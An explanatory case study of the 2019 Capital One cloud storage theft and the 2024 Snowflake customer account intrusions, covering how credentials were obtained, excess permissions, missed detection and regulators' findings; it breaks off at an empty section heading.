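# Bulk data theft from cloud platforms: Capital One in 2019 and Snowflake's customers in 2024

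## How cloud storage and data warehouses control who can copy data

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a Seattle engineer who had once worked for Amazon's cloud division, copied credit-card application data that the American bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. Capital One estimated that the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank learned of it on 17 July 2019, nearly four months after the copying began, when a stranger emailed about leaked data. Between February and October 2024 a small group including a Canadian, Connor Moucka, used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of at least 165 customers of Snowflake, a company that hosts very large databases. The group took billions of records and downloaded terabytes of data, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. According to CyberScoop's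 *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks*, that theft came to light in April 2024, when the security firm Mandiant began investigating stolen records without yet knowing whose database they came from. Security specialists call it external notification when an organization learns of a breach from an outsider, such as a researcher, the police or the thief.

By the providers' accounts, neither theft required a flaw in the storage product. Amazon blamed a customer's misconfigured firewall. Snowflake reported no vulnerability in its products, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Unauthorized user access to Snowflake customer accounts* (2024). The thieves obtained working credentials and used them to copy the data.

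### Buckets, roles and temporary credentials

Companies that keep files in Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), mostly use a storage service called S3. S3 keeps files in named containers called buckets, and a large company can have hundreds of them. To read a file, a program sends a request over the network with the names of the bucket and the file. The program must sign the request with credentials, secret keys that prove who is asking. Amazon's software verifies the signature, checks whether that identity has permission to read the file, and either returns the file or refuses the request.

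The customer then has to decide where the program will keep its keys. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* (IAM is Amazon's permission system, and EC2 is its service for renting servers) explains why this is difficult. Someone has to get the keys onto every server safely, including servers that Amazon starts automatically, and then keep replacing them. Amazon's solution is the role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The customer creates a role, states who may take it on, lists the actions and data it covers, and attaches it to a server. Programs on that server then collect temporary credentials for the role and use them to sign their requests. A server can have only one role, but a customer can attach the same role to any number of servers.

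The programs get their credentials from the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud server looks up information about itself, including its role's credentials. In the service's original version, one plain web request is enough to get them. The reply is a few lines of text containing an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The service requires no password because its design assumes that anything able to reach the address is already running on the server.

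AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that Amazon automatically replaces a server's temporary credentials, making new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. The same page explains how to use the credentials from outside the server by supplying the two keys and the token, so by default they are not tied to that machine. Expiry limits the damage from a single stolen set, but an attacker who can still reach the server can fetch another, as Rich (2019) pointed out in *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach*.

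The assumption behind the missing password fails for servers that send requests for other people. A proxy, for example, receives a web request from outside and passes it on. If an outsider can get such a server to pass a request to its own metadata service, the outsider may receive the credentials in the reply. Tricking a server into sending a request on the attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). AWS's page warns of this danger and lists HTTP proxies among the services at risk. Krebs on Security reported in 2019 that Thompson got into Capital One through a misconfigured firewall that relayed requests in this way.

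### Logging in to a data warehouse

A data warehouse is a database service built to store and query very large tables. A phone company might keep a row for every call its customers make, and its analysts might ask for the total per region per month. Snowflake runs such a service on several cloud providers' infrastructure and has more than 13,000 customers, according to Markovic (2026), in *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*. A Snowflake user writes a query and gets back rows, rather than requesting a file as in S3. To load or download files, customers place them in a stage, a storage area inside Snowflake or attached to it.

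Customers normally reach Snowflake over the public internet, through a browser or a program. Snowflake recommends that they log in through single sign-on, in which the customer's own identity system verifies each user. They can instead use a credential issued by Snowflake, such as a password or, for programs, a pair of cryptographic keys. Each user's role again determines what they can read, down to individual rows of a table if the customer chooses.

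A password alone is weak proof of identity, partly because of infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session data from an infected computer. In 2024, Snowflake customers could add two further protections, both optional. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, typically a confirmation on the user's phone. A network policy limits which internet addresses may connect, so a company could, for example, block logins from outside its offices even if they used a valid password. If an account had neither protection, a stolen password worked from anywhere in the world.

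### Why a bulk copy is an ordinary request

Anyone with valid credentials can send the same requests as their rightful owner. The provider's software checks whether the credentials are genuine and whether the identity has permission to perform this action on this data. The result doesn't depend on the purpose of the request or, unless the customer has set a limit, on the amount of data. The software could hardly block bulk copying by default, because backup programs copy whole buckets every night and analysts have good reasons to export whole tables.

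The 2019 case shows that a role can have permissions it does not normally use. According to FBI agent Joel Martini's sworn statement, *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), the role whose credentials Thompson used did not list the bank's buckets in the ordinary course of business. It had permission to list them, however, so Amazon's software returned the list, as it would have for any permitted request.

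In a company's own data centre, the database sits behind the company's firewall, and egress (data leaving a system or network) crosses equipment the company runs. The company can at least see a sudden surge in outgoing traffic. Data in S3 travels from Amazon's network to whoever requested it, and may never cross the customer's own firewall. Martini traced the commands against Capital One's storage to a commercial service and the Tor network, both of which hide their users' addresses. Snowflake's customers were in a similar position because their tables were already on another company's infrastructure.

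The provider can log each request for the customer to review, and Capital One used such logs to reconstruct what had happened. But logs can alert a customer to a theft only if a person or program is monitoring them for the right signs. Customers can also set up a data perimeter, a set of rules that let only trusted identities reach trusted data from expected networks, so that the software also checks where a request comes from before releasing data.

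Encryption at rest means that the provider stores data in scrambled form and keeps the keys separately. Snowflake does this by default for files in its internal stages and replaces the keys every 30 days. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it does not stop someone with a valid login, because the service decrypts the data for any identity that has permission to read it. Rich noted that some of Capital One's buckets, perhaps all of them, were apparently encrypted, and the data was stolen anyway. Snowflake also sells an option in which the customer holds part of the master key and can withdraw it to cut off Snowflake's access to the data. Until the customer does so, a thief with a working password can still read the tables.

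Capital One had encrypted or tokenized some fields within its files, notably most Social Security numbers. Tokenizing replaces a number with a stand-in and keeps the real value in another system, so anyone who reads the file sees only the stand-in, whatever permissions they have over the bucket. The bank reported that over 99 percent of Social Security numbers were not compromised, but about 120,000 were. Names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories were not encrypted or tokenized.

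### How provider and customer divide the work

Cloud companies publish a shared responsibility model that divides security duties between them and their customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare server must update its operating system and configure its firewall. With S3, Amazon manages the operating system and the platform, while the customer controls data, encryption options and permissions. Snowflake's model has three parties because Snowflake is itself a customer of the cloud providers.

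| Duty | Amazon S3 | Snowflake in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, physical network | Amazon | The cloud provider underneath |
| The service's own software | Amazon | Snowflake |
| Encryption of stored data | Customer chooses among Amazon's options | Snowflake, by default |
| Proof of identity at login | Customer | Customer, within what Snowflake offers |
| Which data each identity may read | Customer | Customer |
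| Which addresses may connect | Customer | Customer, through a network policy |

Under this division of responsibility, the customers were responsible for the failures behind both thefts, and both providers said so. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the intrusion came from a misconfigured firewall and "not the underlying infrastructure". Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, disagreed, arguing that SSRF was a well-known problem that customers found hard to prevent, and that Amazon had built no defence against it into its platform. He said Google, by contrast, already required extra identifying information in requests to its metadata service, but conceded that the same change at Amazon could break a lot of existing software.

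People disagreed more sharply about who was to blame for the Snowflake thefts. The company mostly blamed customers who had not used MFA, CIO Dive reported in June 2024. But Snowflake did not turn MFA on by default, and it gave customers' administrators no way to require it within Snowflake. Ofer Maor of the security company Mitiga observed that this left the choice to each user. Administrators could still have set a network policy, or sent every login through their own company's sign-on system and required a second proof of identity there. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos wanted providers to remove the insecure option, arguing that people who have the choice keep choosing badly. Kaustubh Medhe of Cyble, a threat-intelligence firm, worried that shifting too much accountability to vendors would make everyone else less careful.

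Both disputes were really about what the default settings should be when a customer opens an account. The shared responsibility model specifies who must change a setting, but not what its default should be.

### Over-privileged identities and blast radius

Suppose an online shop keeps its files in 40 buckets. One holds product photographs, another holds payroll, and several hold customers' orders. A server shrinks the photographs for the shop's website, so its role needs to read only the bucket that holds them. The developer, in a hurry, gives the role permission to read all 40. The website works just as well with the broader permission, so nothing prompts anyone to narrow it.

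That role is now an over-privileged identity, meaning a user or role that is allowed to do more than its job requires. Its blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach by compromising it, has grown from one bucket of photographs to all of the shop's records. If the developer attaches the same role to ten servers, a weakness in any one exposes all 40 buckets.

AWS acknowledges in its guide to roles that customers sometimes grant a new role more permissions than the application requires. It offers a tool that drafts a narrower set from logs of what the role has actually done. Krebs on Security's account of Capital One fits this pattern of excess permissions. The firewall's role could list the files in the bank's buckets and read their contents, which is broad access for a firewall. In his statement, Martini is slightly more cautious about the extent of that access. He writes that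 Thompson's list named more than 700 folders or buckets, and that the role could copy from those for which it had the necessary permission.

Narrowing permissions does little to protect an account that needs broad access. An analyst who studies call patterns across a whole phone network may need the whole table of calls, and anyone who breaks into that analyst's account could reach every record in the table. The account's safety depends mostly on how hard it is to log in as the analyst and on what the account can export.

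### How long a copy takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs to move the data:

transfer time = size / rate

Storage is usually measured in bytes and network speed in bits per second, with eight bits to the byte. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes.

The rate in the formula is the speed of the slowest link between the provider and the thief, and requests for many small files add some delay. Compressing the data beforehand shortens the transfer. The formula holds for any kind of file, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. At this speed, a weekly review of the logs comes days too late to stop the theft of a terabyte. To gain time, a defender has to reduce how much data one identity can reach or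 limit how fast data can leave.

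## The theft from Capital One's cloud storage, March to July 2019

Thompson apparently did not single out Capital One. According to *USA v. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's appeals ruling on her sentence, she had worked on S3 as a systems engineer and began looking for weaknesses among Amazon's customers in general more than two years after leaving the company. She ran a program that scanned millions of internet addresses associated with AWS. Cassidy (2023), in *Clouded Judgment*, a magazine account of the case, compared this to trying 37 million doorknobs. Thompson spent hundreds of hours on the scheme, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

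The program looked for one kind of mistake in the settings of web application firewalls, programs that many companies put in front of their websites to inspect incoming requests and block those that look like known attacks. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), Thompson was looking for firewalls whose settings let outside commands reach the server and run there. When she found one, she sent a command that returned the credentials of a role belonging to the customer.

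According to the Ninth Circuit, she collected credentials from at least 200 organizations this way and took data from at least 30 of them. The judges wrote that she ran her copying command where the credentials permitted it. Some of the other 170 or so may therefore have lost no data because their roles could read very little, though the judges did not explain the difference between the two numbers.

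### The commands and the log entries

Investigators could reconstruct the Capital One theft in detail because Thompson had written down how she did it. The email that alerted the bank in July pointed to a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file, dated 21 April 2019, contained a server's address, three commands and a list of more than 700 buckets.

Martini described the commands in the FBI complaint, relying on the bank's analysis:

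1. A command to the server obtained credentials for a role whose name he partly masked, `*****-WAF-Role`. WAF stands for web application firewall.
2. A "List Buckets" command used the role to get the names of the bank's buckets.
3. A "Sync" command used the role to copy the contents of those buckets that it had permission to read.

Sync is a standard tool for keeping two copies of a folder identical, so a thief can use it to copy a whole bucket without naming each file. Capital One tried the commands and found that they all worked. The names on the list matched its buckets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Thompson sent the copies to a server in her home.

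The bank then searched its logs for similar activity. The earliest entry Martini gives is from 12 March 2019, when someone tried to reach the bank's data through IPredator, a commercial service that hides users' IP addresses.

The theft came ten days later, on 22 March. Someone used the firewall role to list the buckets several times, from addresses that Martini believed to be exit points of the Tor network. The same day, someone used the role to run the sync command several times, partly from another IPredator address, and copied files that included credit-card applications. Capital One dated the unauthorized access to 22 and 23 March.

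On 21 April someone listed the buckets again, also through IPredator, and the time in the bank's logs matched the time on the GitHub file. Martini reports no copying on that date. The temporary credentials from March would have expired long before, so Thompson presumably collected new ones, which would mean the hole in the firewall was still open a month after the theft. The charge covers the period up to 17 July, when the bank received the email, but the last intrusion for which the complaint gives a log entry was on 21 April.

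Thompson's posts connected her to the copied files. Martini explained that the sync command would have put the files in a directory named after the role. On 26 June, Thompson posted a list of files on the messaging service Slack, and two of them included the role's name. On 4 July, she asked online about a file that, according to the bank's logs, she had copied on 22 March.

### How Thompson got the credentials

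Most accounts describe the theft as an SSRF attack on Amazon's metadata service, but the complaint mentions neither. Martini wrote only that a firewall misconfiguration let commands reach the server and run there, and that one of those commands obtained credentials. Engineers could interpret that description in more than one way in the summer of 2019.

*A Technical Analysis of the Capital One Cloud Misconfiguration Breach* (Stella, 2019) took it to mean that Thompson had got onto the server and was typing commands there. Josh Stella, a former Amazon employee and co-founder of the cloud company Fugue, guessed that the bank had left a network port open, perhaps for maintenance. He tested this kind of attack in his own Amazon account. He started on a server whose role could not read the stored files, and used the role's other permissions to swap it for a more powerful one. He also doubted that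 the server was a firewall, because companies often "borrow" a role created for one purpose for another. Stella made clear that much of this was speculation.

A source with direct knowledge of the investigation described a simpler method to Krebs on Security. The server was running ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall, and Thompson got the role's credentials by making the firewall relay a request to the metadata service. If so, she never needed to log in to the server.

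Later evidence mostly supports the source. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden on 13 August 2019 that "we believe a SSRF attack was used", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Thompson's lawyers gave a similar account, arguing that the servers had automatically returned credentials to her in response to legitimate commands, according to Judge Robert Lasnik's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). The trial also dealt with a handwritten note that had reached an Amazon engineer in May 2019. It described an open proxy that could reach credentials at "IMS", presumably the instance metadata service. The proxy's address turned out to be Capital One's.

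The log entries also fit this account better than Stella's. If Thompson had run the list and sync commands on the bank's server, Amazon would normally have recorded them as coming from that server. The bank instead found Tor and IPredator addresses, which suggests that she took the credentials and used them from elsewhere. She may still have logged in to the server earlier, but the events described in the court papers can be explained without such a login.

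So SSRF is very likely, although the exact setting that made it possible is not public. Capital One declined to discuss the details with Krebs on Security. Cassidy reported that Michael Fisk, the bank's deputy chief information security officer, acknowledged a "misconfiguration" of the firewall at the trial.

Amazon accepted that Thompson had used SSRF but disputed its importance. Schmidt wrote that it "was not the primary factor". According to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, a company spokesperson said SSRF was one of many steps Thompson took after gaining access, and that she could have used other methods instead. This order of events seems to conflict with the account from Krebs's source, in which Thompson got in through the relayed request, making the misconfiguration and the SSRF part of a single step. Amazon had a reason to treat the two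 as separate, since Capital One was responsible for the firewall's settings and the metadata service was Amazon's own product.

### Why a firewall's role could read card applications

A web application firewall inspects requests as they pass through it. It may need to fetch its rules from storage and save its logs there, so it is normal for its server to have a role that grants this access, but the firewall does not need to read customers' credit-card applications.

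Krebs's source could not explain why the role had such broad access. Schmidt thought the permissions Capital One had set were "likely broader than intended", which would make the extra access accidental. Stella's point about borrowed roles suggests how this could happen. If the bank had used the same role for several kinds of server, the role would have needed permissions for all of them. He added that if Capital One had knowingly given a firewall access to personal data, the design was naive, because a single firewall mistake could defeat every other defence.

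The bank's logs contain some evidence that the firewall was not using this access. The role opened one of the files copied on 22 March only once between 1 January and 20 July 2019, and that was during the theft. This covers only one file, but it is consistent with Martini's statement that the role did not normally list buckets either. The bank could probably have removed both permissions without disrupting the firewall.

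The role could also decrypt data, a third permission it did not need. Capital One encrypted its stored data as standard, but the bank acknowledged that "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data".

If the bank had instead limited the role to a firewall's work, with permission to read one bucket of rules and add logs to another, the misconfigured firewall would still have let Thompson collect the credentials. But Amazon's software would have blocked her from listing the buckets, so she would have had to guess their names. It would also have blocked her from copying any bucket except the one with the rules. Counting the log bucket, she would have had access to two of more than 700 buckets, or less than 0.3 percent.

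If the role had been limited to the firewall's rules and logs, an attacker could still have made use of the rules, and the logs could have contained personal data if they recorded what visitors typed into forms. But the bank would have had a much smaller problem, and the stored applications of 106 million people would have been out of reach. It is less clear how many buckets the actual role could read, since Krebs's source and Martini differed on this.

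### What Thompson took

Most of the data came from credit card applications. Capital One estimated that the theft affected 100 million people in the United States, which Cassidy noted was close to 40 percent of the country's adults. The Ninth Circuit later used a slightly lower figure, 98 million. The files contained names, addresses, dates of birth, credit scores, credit limits, balances and payment histories, according to The Hacker News (2019). They also contained fragments of transaction records from 2016, 2017 and 2018, PBS reported.

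Investigators found a spreadsheet on Thompson's computer that apparently combined much of this, with a line for each applicant. Prosecutor Andrew Friedman told a court in October 2019 that some columns held codes that meant nothing to the government, such as one for the card offer a person had received. Others held names, dates of birth and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, according to CyberScoop's *Accused Capital One hacker had as much as 30 terabytes*.

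The counts of the most sensitive numbers rose after the arrest:

| Type of number | FBI complaint, 29 July 2019 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Social Security numbers | about 120,000 | about 140,000, then about 4,700 more in 2021 |
| US bank account numbers | about 77,000 | about 80,000 |
| Canadian Social Insurance numbers | no figure | about 1 million |

Capital One was still analysing the stolen files in January 2021, a year and a half after it discovered the theft, when it found the last 4,700 Social Security numbers in them. Even the owner of tables this large may need a long time to work out what they contain.

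The theft exposed about 140,000 Social Security numbers among 100 million Americans, or roughly one person in 700. The count was so low mainly because the bank had tokenized most Social Security numbers, as well as account numbers, and the firewall role's ability to decrypt files did not reverse the tokenization.

Canadians fared much worse, with 1 million Social Insurance numbers exposed among 6 million people, or about one in six. Capital One did not list these numbers among the most notable fields it tokenized, and the figures suggest that it protected them far less consistently than those fields. The names, addresses and dates of birth, which were not tokenized, are useful to an identity thief even without the government number, and they are hard to change.

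The Ninth Circuit found that Thompson did not sell or distribute the data, although she looked into ways to profit from it and threatened to release it.

### The other organizations and the mining

The complaint of July 2019 charged Thompson only with the theft from Capital One, though Martini suspected other intrusions from her posts. A month later prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2019) that she had stolen from more than 30 organizations, and described three of them besides the bank. They added four more in the superseding indictment of 2021. They named only Capital One, but the descriptions and dates show how varied the victims of the scan were:

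| Approximate date of intrusion, 2019 | Organization |
|---|---|
| 5 March | A company providing data and threat protection |
| 7 March | A company specializing in digital rights management |
| 12 March | A company making software for call centres |
| 22 March | Capital One |
| 28 March | A company providing learning technology to universities |
| 5 April | A telecommunications conglomerate outside the United States |
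| No date given | A state agency |
| No date given | A public research university |

Thompson had thus broken into at least three other companies before she copied the bank's data, and one of them sold data protection.

Security researchers soon suggested names for some of the other victims. Morris (2019), in *New Indictment Alleges Capital One Hacker Also Hit a University*, listed the Ohio Department of Transportation, the telecommunications company Vodafone and Michigan State University, all of which were then investigating whether they had been breached. The U.S. Attorney's Office later confirmed that Michigan State was a victim when it announced Thompson's sentence.

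The government seized "multiple terabytes" of data stolen from these organizations, according to a court filing that Fortune (2019) quoted. Prosecutors said that some of the intrusions did not involve personal information. CyberScoop reported that investigators had 20 to 30 terabytes of data, in millions of files, by October. Neither figure shows how much came from Capital One.

Moving that much data to a house in Seattle was feasible. At 1 gigabit per second, 20 to 30 terabytes takes 44 to 67 hours to transfer. At a tenth of that speed it takes 19 to 28 days, still less than the month between the first and last intrusions in the table. Thompson compressed the stolen data after downloading it, so she may have transferred more than the investigators held.

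She also used the stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing large amounts of computation in return for payments in a digital currency. According to the Ninth Circuit, Thompson created new virtual servers in her victims' Amazon accounts and ran mining software on them. The payments went to her digital wallet, while Amazon billed the victims for the computing. She then deleted evidence of the mining from their logs.

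To mine cryptocurrency, she needed roles with permission to start new servers, which a firewall would rarely need. The mining therefore depended on excess permissions, as the copying did, but it put the victims' money at risk as well as their data. It also gave them another chance to notice her, since people who never look at access logs can see an unexplained rise in a cloud bill.

Thompson made about $10,000 from mining, by Cassidy's account, but the true figure may be higher. Shortly before the trial, the government discovered another wallet, from which she had withdrawn about $40,000 while awaiting trial, and the Ninth Circuit treated that money as mining proceeds too. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the mining began by 10 March 2019 and continued until at least 5 August. The FBI had arrested her on 29 July, so her software was apparently still running at her victims' expense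 a week later.

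## Why Capital One learned of the theft from a stranger's email

Thompson started the events that led to her arrest shortly after midnight on 18 June 2019, when she sent private Twitter messages to Kat Valentine, an information security consultant in California who did not know her. According to Martini's complaint, Thompson wrote that she was exposing Capital One's data and wanted to distribute the buckets. By Cassidy's account, Valentine suspected a friend was playing a prank and at first ignored the messages. She eventually asked why a stranger would confess to her, did not like the answers, and blocked Thompson.

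On 4 July a friend pointed Valentine to a provocative public tweet from the same account. They looked at Thompson's GitHub links again and concluded that the links concerned stolen credit-card data. Valentine hesitated for almost two more weeks, then at 1:25 a.m. on 17 July emailed the address that Capital One maintains for outsiders to report security problems. She told the bank that some of its S3 data seemed to have leaked, gave the link, and offered to help track down whoever was behind it.

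Michael Fisk, the deputy security chief, cleared his calendar the next morning. On 19 July Valentine sent screenshots of her conversation with Thompson. The bank concluded that day that someone had broken in and then contacted the FBI, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in BigDATAwire's *Capital One Hack Highlights Poor Data Security Practices* (2019). A suspect was easy to identify because the GitHub link contained Thompson's full name. The FBI arrested her 12 days after the email that alerted the bank.

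### The 117 days

Between the copying on 22 March and Valentine's email, 117 days passed. Several things happened in that time that could have alerted the bank:

| Date in 2019 | Days since the copying | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | 30 | Someone lists the buckets again, and Thompson saves the commands and the list on GitHub |
| May | 40 to 70 | An Amazon engineer receives the handwritten note about an open proxy |
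| 18 June | 88 | Thompson writes to Valentine |
| 26 and 27 June | 96 and 97 | Thompson posts about stolen files on Slack |
| 4 July | 104 | Thompson asks online about one of the stolen files |
| 17 July | 117 | Valentine emails the bank |

The note in May was an earlier tip from outside the bank. The engineer, Eric Brandwine, photographed it and sent the picture to Amazon's on-call staff. Amazon told Capital One, but the bank found nothing it considered worth pursuing, Cassidy reported. The note came too late to prevent the March theft, but if the bank had found the hole in May, it would have learned of the theft at least 47 days sooner.

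What the bank checked after Amazon passed on the note is not public. The note gave an address and a weakness, but it named no contact and didn't mention stolen data. Valentine's email was much harder to dismiss because it led to a file containing the bank's own bucket names. Nobody established who wrote the note. Thompson's lawyers suggested that she might have written it, which Judge Lasnik called "an unproven fact".

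Thompson also discussed the thefts where outsiders could read her posts. The invitation to her Slack channel was on a public page of Meetup, a site for organizing local groups. The journalist Brian Krebs joined the channel on the evening of her arrest and read many months of posts (Krebs on Security, 2019). On 27 June, when another user told her not to go to jail, she replied that she was using IPredator and Tor to reach S3, and that she was archiving the files because she wanted them off her server.

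Capital One would have struggled to find one person's chat channel, but the GitHub file was easier to find because it listed the bank's buckets by name. If the page was open to search, a routine search for those names might have found it within days of 21 April. Capital One's cybersecurity unit was responsible for scanning the internet for signs of a breach, as well as for the firewalls' settings, according to GigaLaw's *Capital One Employees Raised Concerns Before Data Breach*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

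### The evidence in the bank's logs

Capital One could have discovered the theft from its own logs, which showed three oddities: a firewall's role listing buckets, requests arriving through Tor and IPredator's virtual private network (VPN), and a file that the role read only during the theft. The bank must have had records of individual file reads going back months to establish the third, so its logging was fairly thorough.

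In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues at MIT and the Brazilian bank C6 concluded that Capital One had the logs but lacked adequate means to detect the theft or raise an alert. They compared each step of the attack with a widely used list of security practices from the US standards agency NIST, and found that monitoring for unauthorized connections and software was relevant to every step. They inferred these failures from public documents and did not inspect Capital One's systems.

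Some of their remedies also fit the theft poorly. They recommended monitoring traffic leaving the bank's servers in Amazon's cloud, assuming that Thompson ran the copying command on one of those servers. If she ran it from elsewhere, as the logged addresses suggest, the files never passed through the bank's servers. Monitoring the storage logs, which they also recommended, would have been far more useful.

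The bank confirmed the intrusion two days after the tip. Securosis, a security research firm, thought the bank had probably used CloudTrail, Amazon's record of commands, in which a given role's commands are "very easy to find". The search is easy for someone who knows which role to look for, and the GitHub file supplied the role, the commands and a date. Without the file, staff would have had to notice a few odd requests among all the legitimate ones.

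In *Capital One* (Sheridan, 2019), an article on the lessons of the breach, Avivah Litan of the research company Gartner pointed out that people cannot do that by reading logs. She recommended behavioural analytics, software that learns what each user or program normally does and flags departures from it. She said Capital One already used such software on some systems, but not on these logs.

### A simple alert rule

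A rule based on two of the three oddities would have caught the theft. For every request that a server's role makes to storage, let *n* be the number of times the role has used the same command in the previous 90 days. Let *A* be a list of addresses belonging to Tor and commercial VPN services. Then:

alert if *n* = 0 and the request comes from an address in *A*

On 22 March, *n* was presumably zero for the listing command, so the rule would have fired on the first request from Tor. The addresses needed for the rule were also public. Tor publishes its exit addresses, and Martini identified IPredator's from public records.

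The same rule would have missed the listing on 21 April. The role had already listed the buckets several times in the previous 90 days, all during the theft, so the command would not have counted as new. A system that learns what is normal from recent activity can come to treat a thief's activity as normal. The bank could have avoided this by comparing each request with a fixed list of commands approved for the role.

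Either half of the rule could also serve as an alert on its own. A firewall server has no obvious reason to contact storage through Tor, so the address alone would have been enough to catch Thompson on both dates. But a more careful thief could rent a server from Amazon and send the requests from there, and only the test for new commands would then have a chance of noticing. (Amazon's own alert for credentials used away from their server uses a related idea.)

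Testing only for new commands would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a bank has 5,000 server roles, and each uses a new command once every 100 days on average. That makes 50 alerts a day, which would take staff nearly 17 hours to check at 20 minutes each. Almost all of them would be harmless, caused by events such as a new version of a program, a yearly report, or a rehearsal for a power failure. If one in a thousand of these requests came from an address in *A*, the combined rule would produce one false alarm every 20 days.

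These numbers are invented, but Capital One probably had more new commands than most banks. Many of its roles would have been used for new tasks in 2019, because it was moving its systems out of eight data centres, a project that Neto and colleagues date from 2014 to about 2021. The address test also raises false alarms, for example when the bank hires testers to attack it or when an outdated list includes an innocent company's address. Customers who visit the bank's website through Tor would not trigger the rule, because it covers only requests to storage.

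It is also easier to write a rule after learning what the thief did. Yet detecting stolen cloud credentials was not a new idea in 2019. A former Netflix engineer had published a series of posts in 2018 on how Netflix did it, according to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019). Capital One hired him as director of cloud security about two months before that article appeared in August, so he was hired after the theft and probably before the tip.

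### How much an alert could have saved

Krebs on Security put the stolen application data at nearly 30 gigabytes. Copying that much takes four minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or 40 minutes at a tenth of that speed. Tor and VPN connections may well have been slower, and the bank said the access occurred on two days, so the copying may have taken longer. Even so, an analyst who read the alert the next morning would probably have been too late to save much of the data.

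To stop the copying, the bank would have had to suspend the role automatically, which is a harder decision than sending an alert because a false alarm could cut a working firewall off from its own rules and logs. Even an alert that someone read a day later would have let the bank close the hole before the April visit and start warning applicants in the spring.

An alarm based on the amount of data might not have worked as well. Amazon told Krebs on Security that its GuardDuty service was designed to raise alarms when unusually large amounts of data moved to or from unexpected places. Thirty gigabytes is a lot for a firewall to read, but very little next to the total traffic of a large bank that keeps most of its systems in the cloud. To catch the theft, the alarm would have had to compare the amount of data each role read with the amount that role usually read.

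The firewall was unlikely to raise an alarm by itself. Evan Johnson of Cloudflare noted that ModSecurity's default rules did not cover SSRF, so the bank's staff would have had to add a rule for it.

### Warnings from the staff

Before the theft came to light, some Capital One employees had complained about high turnover in the cybersecurity unit and delays in installing software to help detect break-ins, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019. The bank had bought the software more than a year earlier, according to Gizmodo Australia's summary of that report. Staff took their concerns to internal auditors and senior executives, and many believed the unit neglected routine work because it was understaffed, according to Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues*.

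The Journal relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances. Fisk testified that the bank had 700 people in cybersecurity and a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which doesn't suggest neglect. But a large department can still lose the people who understand a particular system. At least a dozen experienced security employees left in the months after the bank disclosed the theft, many of them frustrated that executives had not fully addressed problems they raised, according to American Banker's *Daley reunites with Scharf at Wells; Capital One demotes cybersecurity chief*, which also cites the Journal.

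None of these accounts identifies the delayed software or explains whether it would have monitored the storage logs, so it is unclear whether installing it on time would have exposed Thompson.

### The regulator's findings and the missing alerts

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, reached conclusions that partly agree with the staff's. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), a settlement in which Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, traced the problems to the bank's move to the cloud in or around 2015. According to the order, the bank had not assessed the risks effectively before moving and lacked adequate data loss prevention controls, tools that look for sensitive data leaving a company and block it or raise an alarm.

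The order also faults the bank for failing to ensure "effective dispositioning of alerts". Dispositioning an alert means deciding whether to investigate it, pass it to someone more senior, or close it as harmless. The wording implies that the bank's systems produced alerts but staff did not handle them properly.

The OCC found that the bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems and did not report effectively on those they identified. When the auditors did raise certain concerns, the board failed to take effective action to hold managers accountable. This sounds much like the employees' complaint, although the OCC did not say in its order whether the auditors had raised the same concerns.

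The finding on alerts covers the bank's cloud systems in general and does not establish that any alert fired on 22 March. An alert may have gone unread that day, or an analyst may have read one and closed it. There may also have been no tool monitoring the right logs, as Litan's remark about behavioural analytics suggests.

Ross Young, who worked at Capital One during the breach, says in Control D's *Inside the Capital One Breach*, a podcast summary, that the bank's data loss prevention tools did not yet exist in the Amazon region (group of data centres) Thompson used. Amazon opens new regions with only its core services. Young's explanation would fit the OCC's finding. He also says Thompson waited for such a region to open, which is hard to reconcile with a scan of millions of addresses that did not single out Capital One. The court papers do not mention a new region, so his word is the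 only evidence that the tools were missing there.

Young also doubts that a routine scan would have found the hole in the firewall, though Neto and colleagues thought one could have. He says the bank was replacing ModSecurity with another product and had not moved everything over. The old firewall was set up to forward requests in a way that is legitimate for some purposes, so he would not expect a scanner to flag it.

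## What Amazon, the bank and its regulators changed after 2019

In August 2019 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about the Capital One theft. Wyden asked whether Amazon knew about SSRF, and he objected to how much of the security burden the company placed on its customers. Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks, quotes him as writing that if several organizations make similar configuration errors, "it is time to ask whether the underlying technology needs to ...".

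### The dispute between Amazon and two senators

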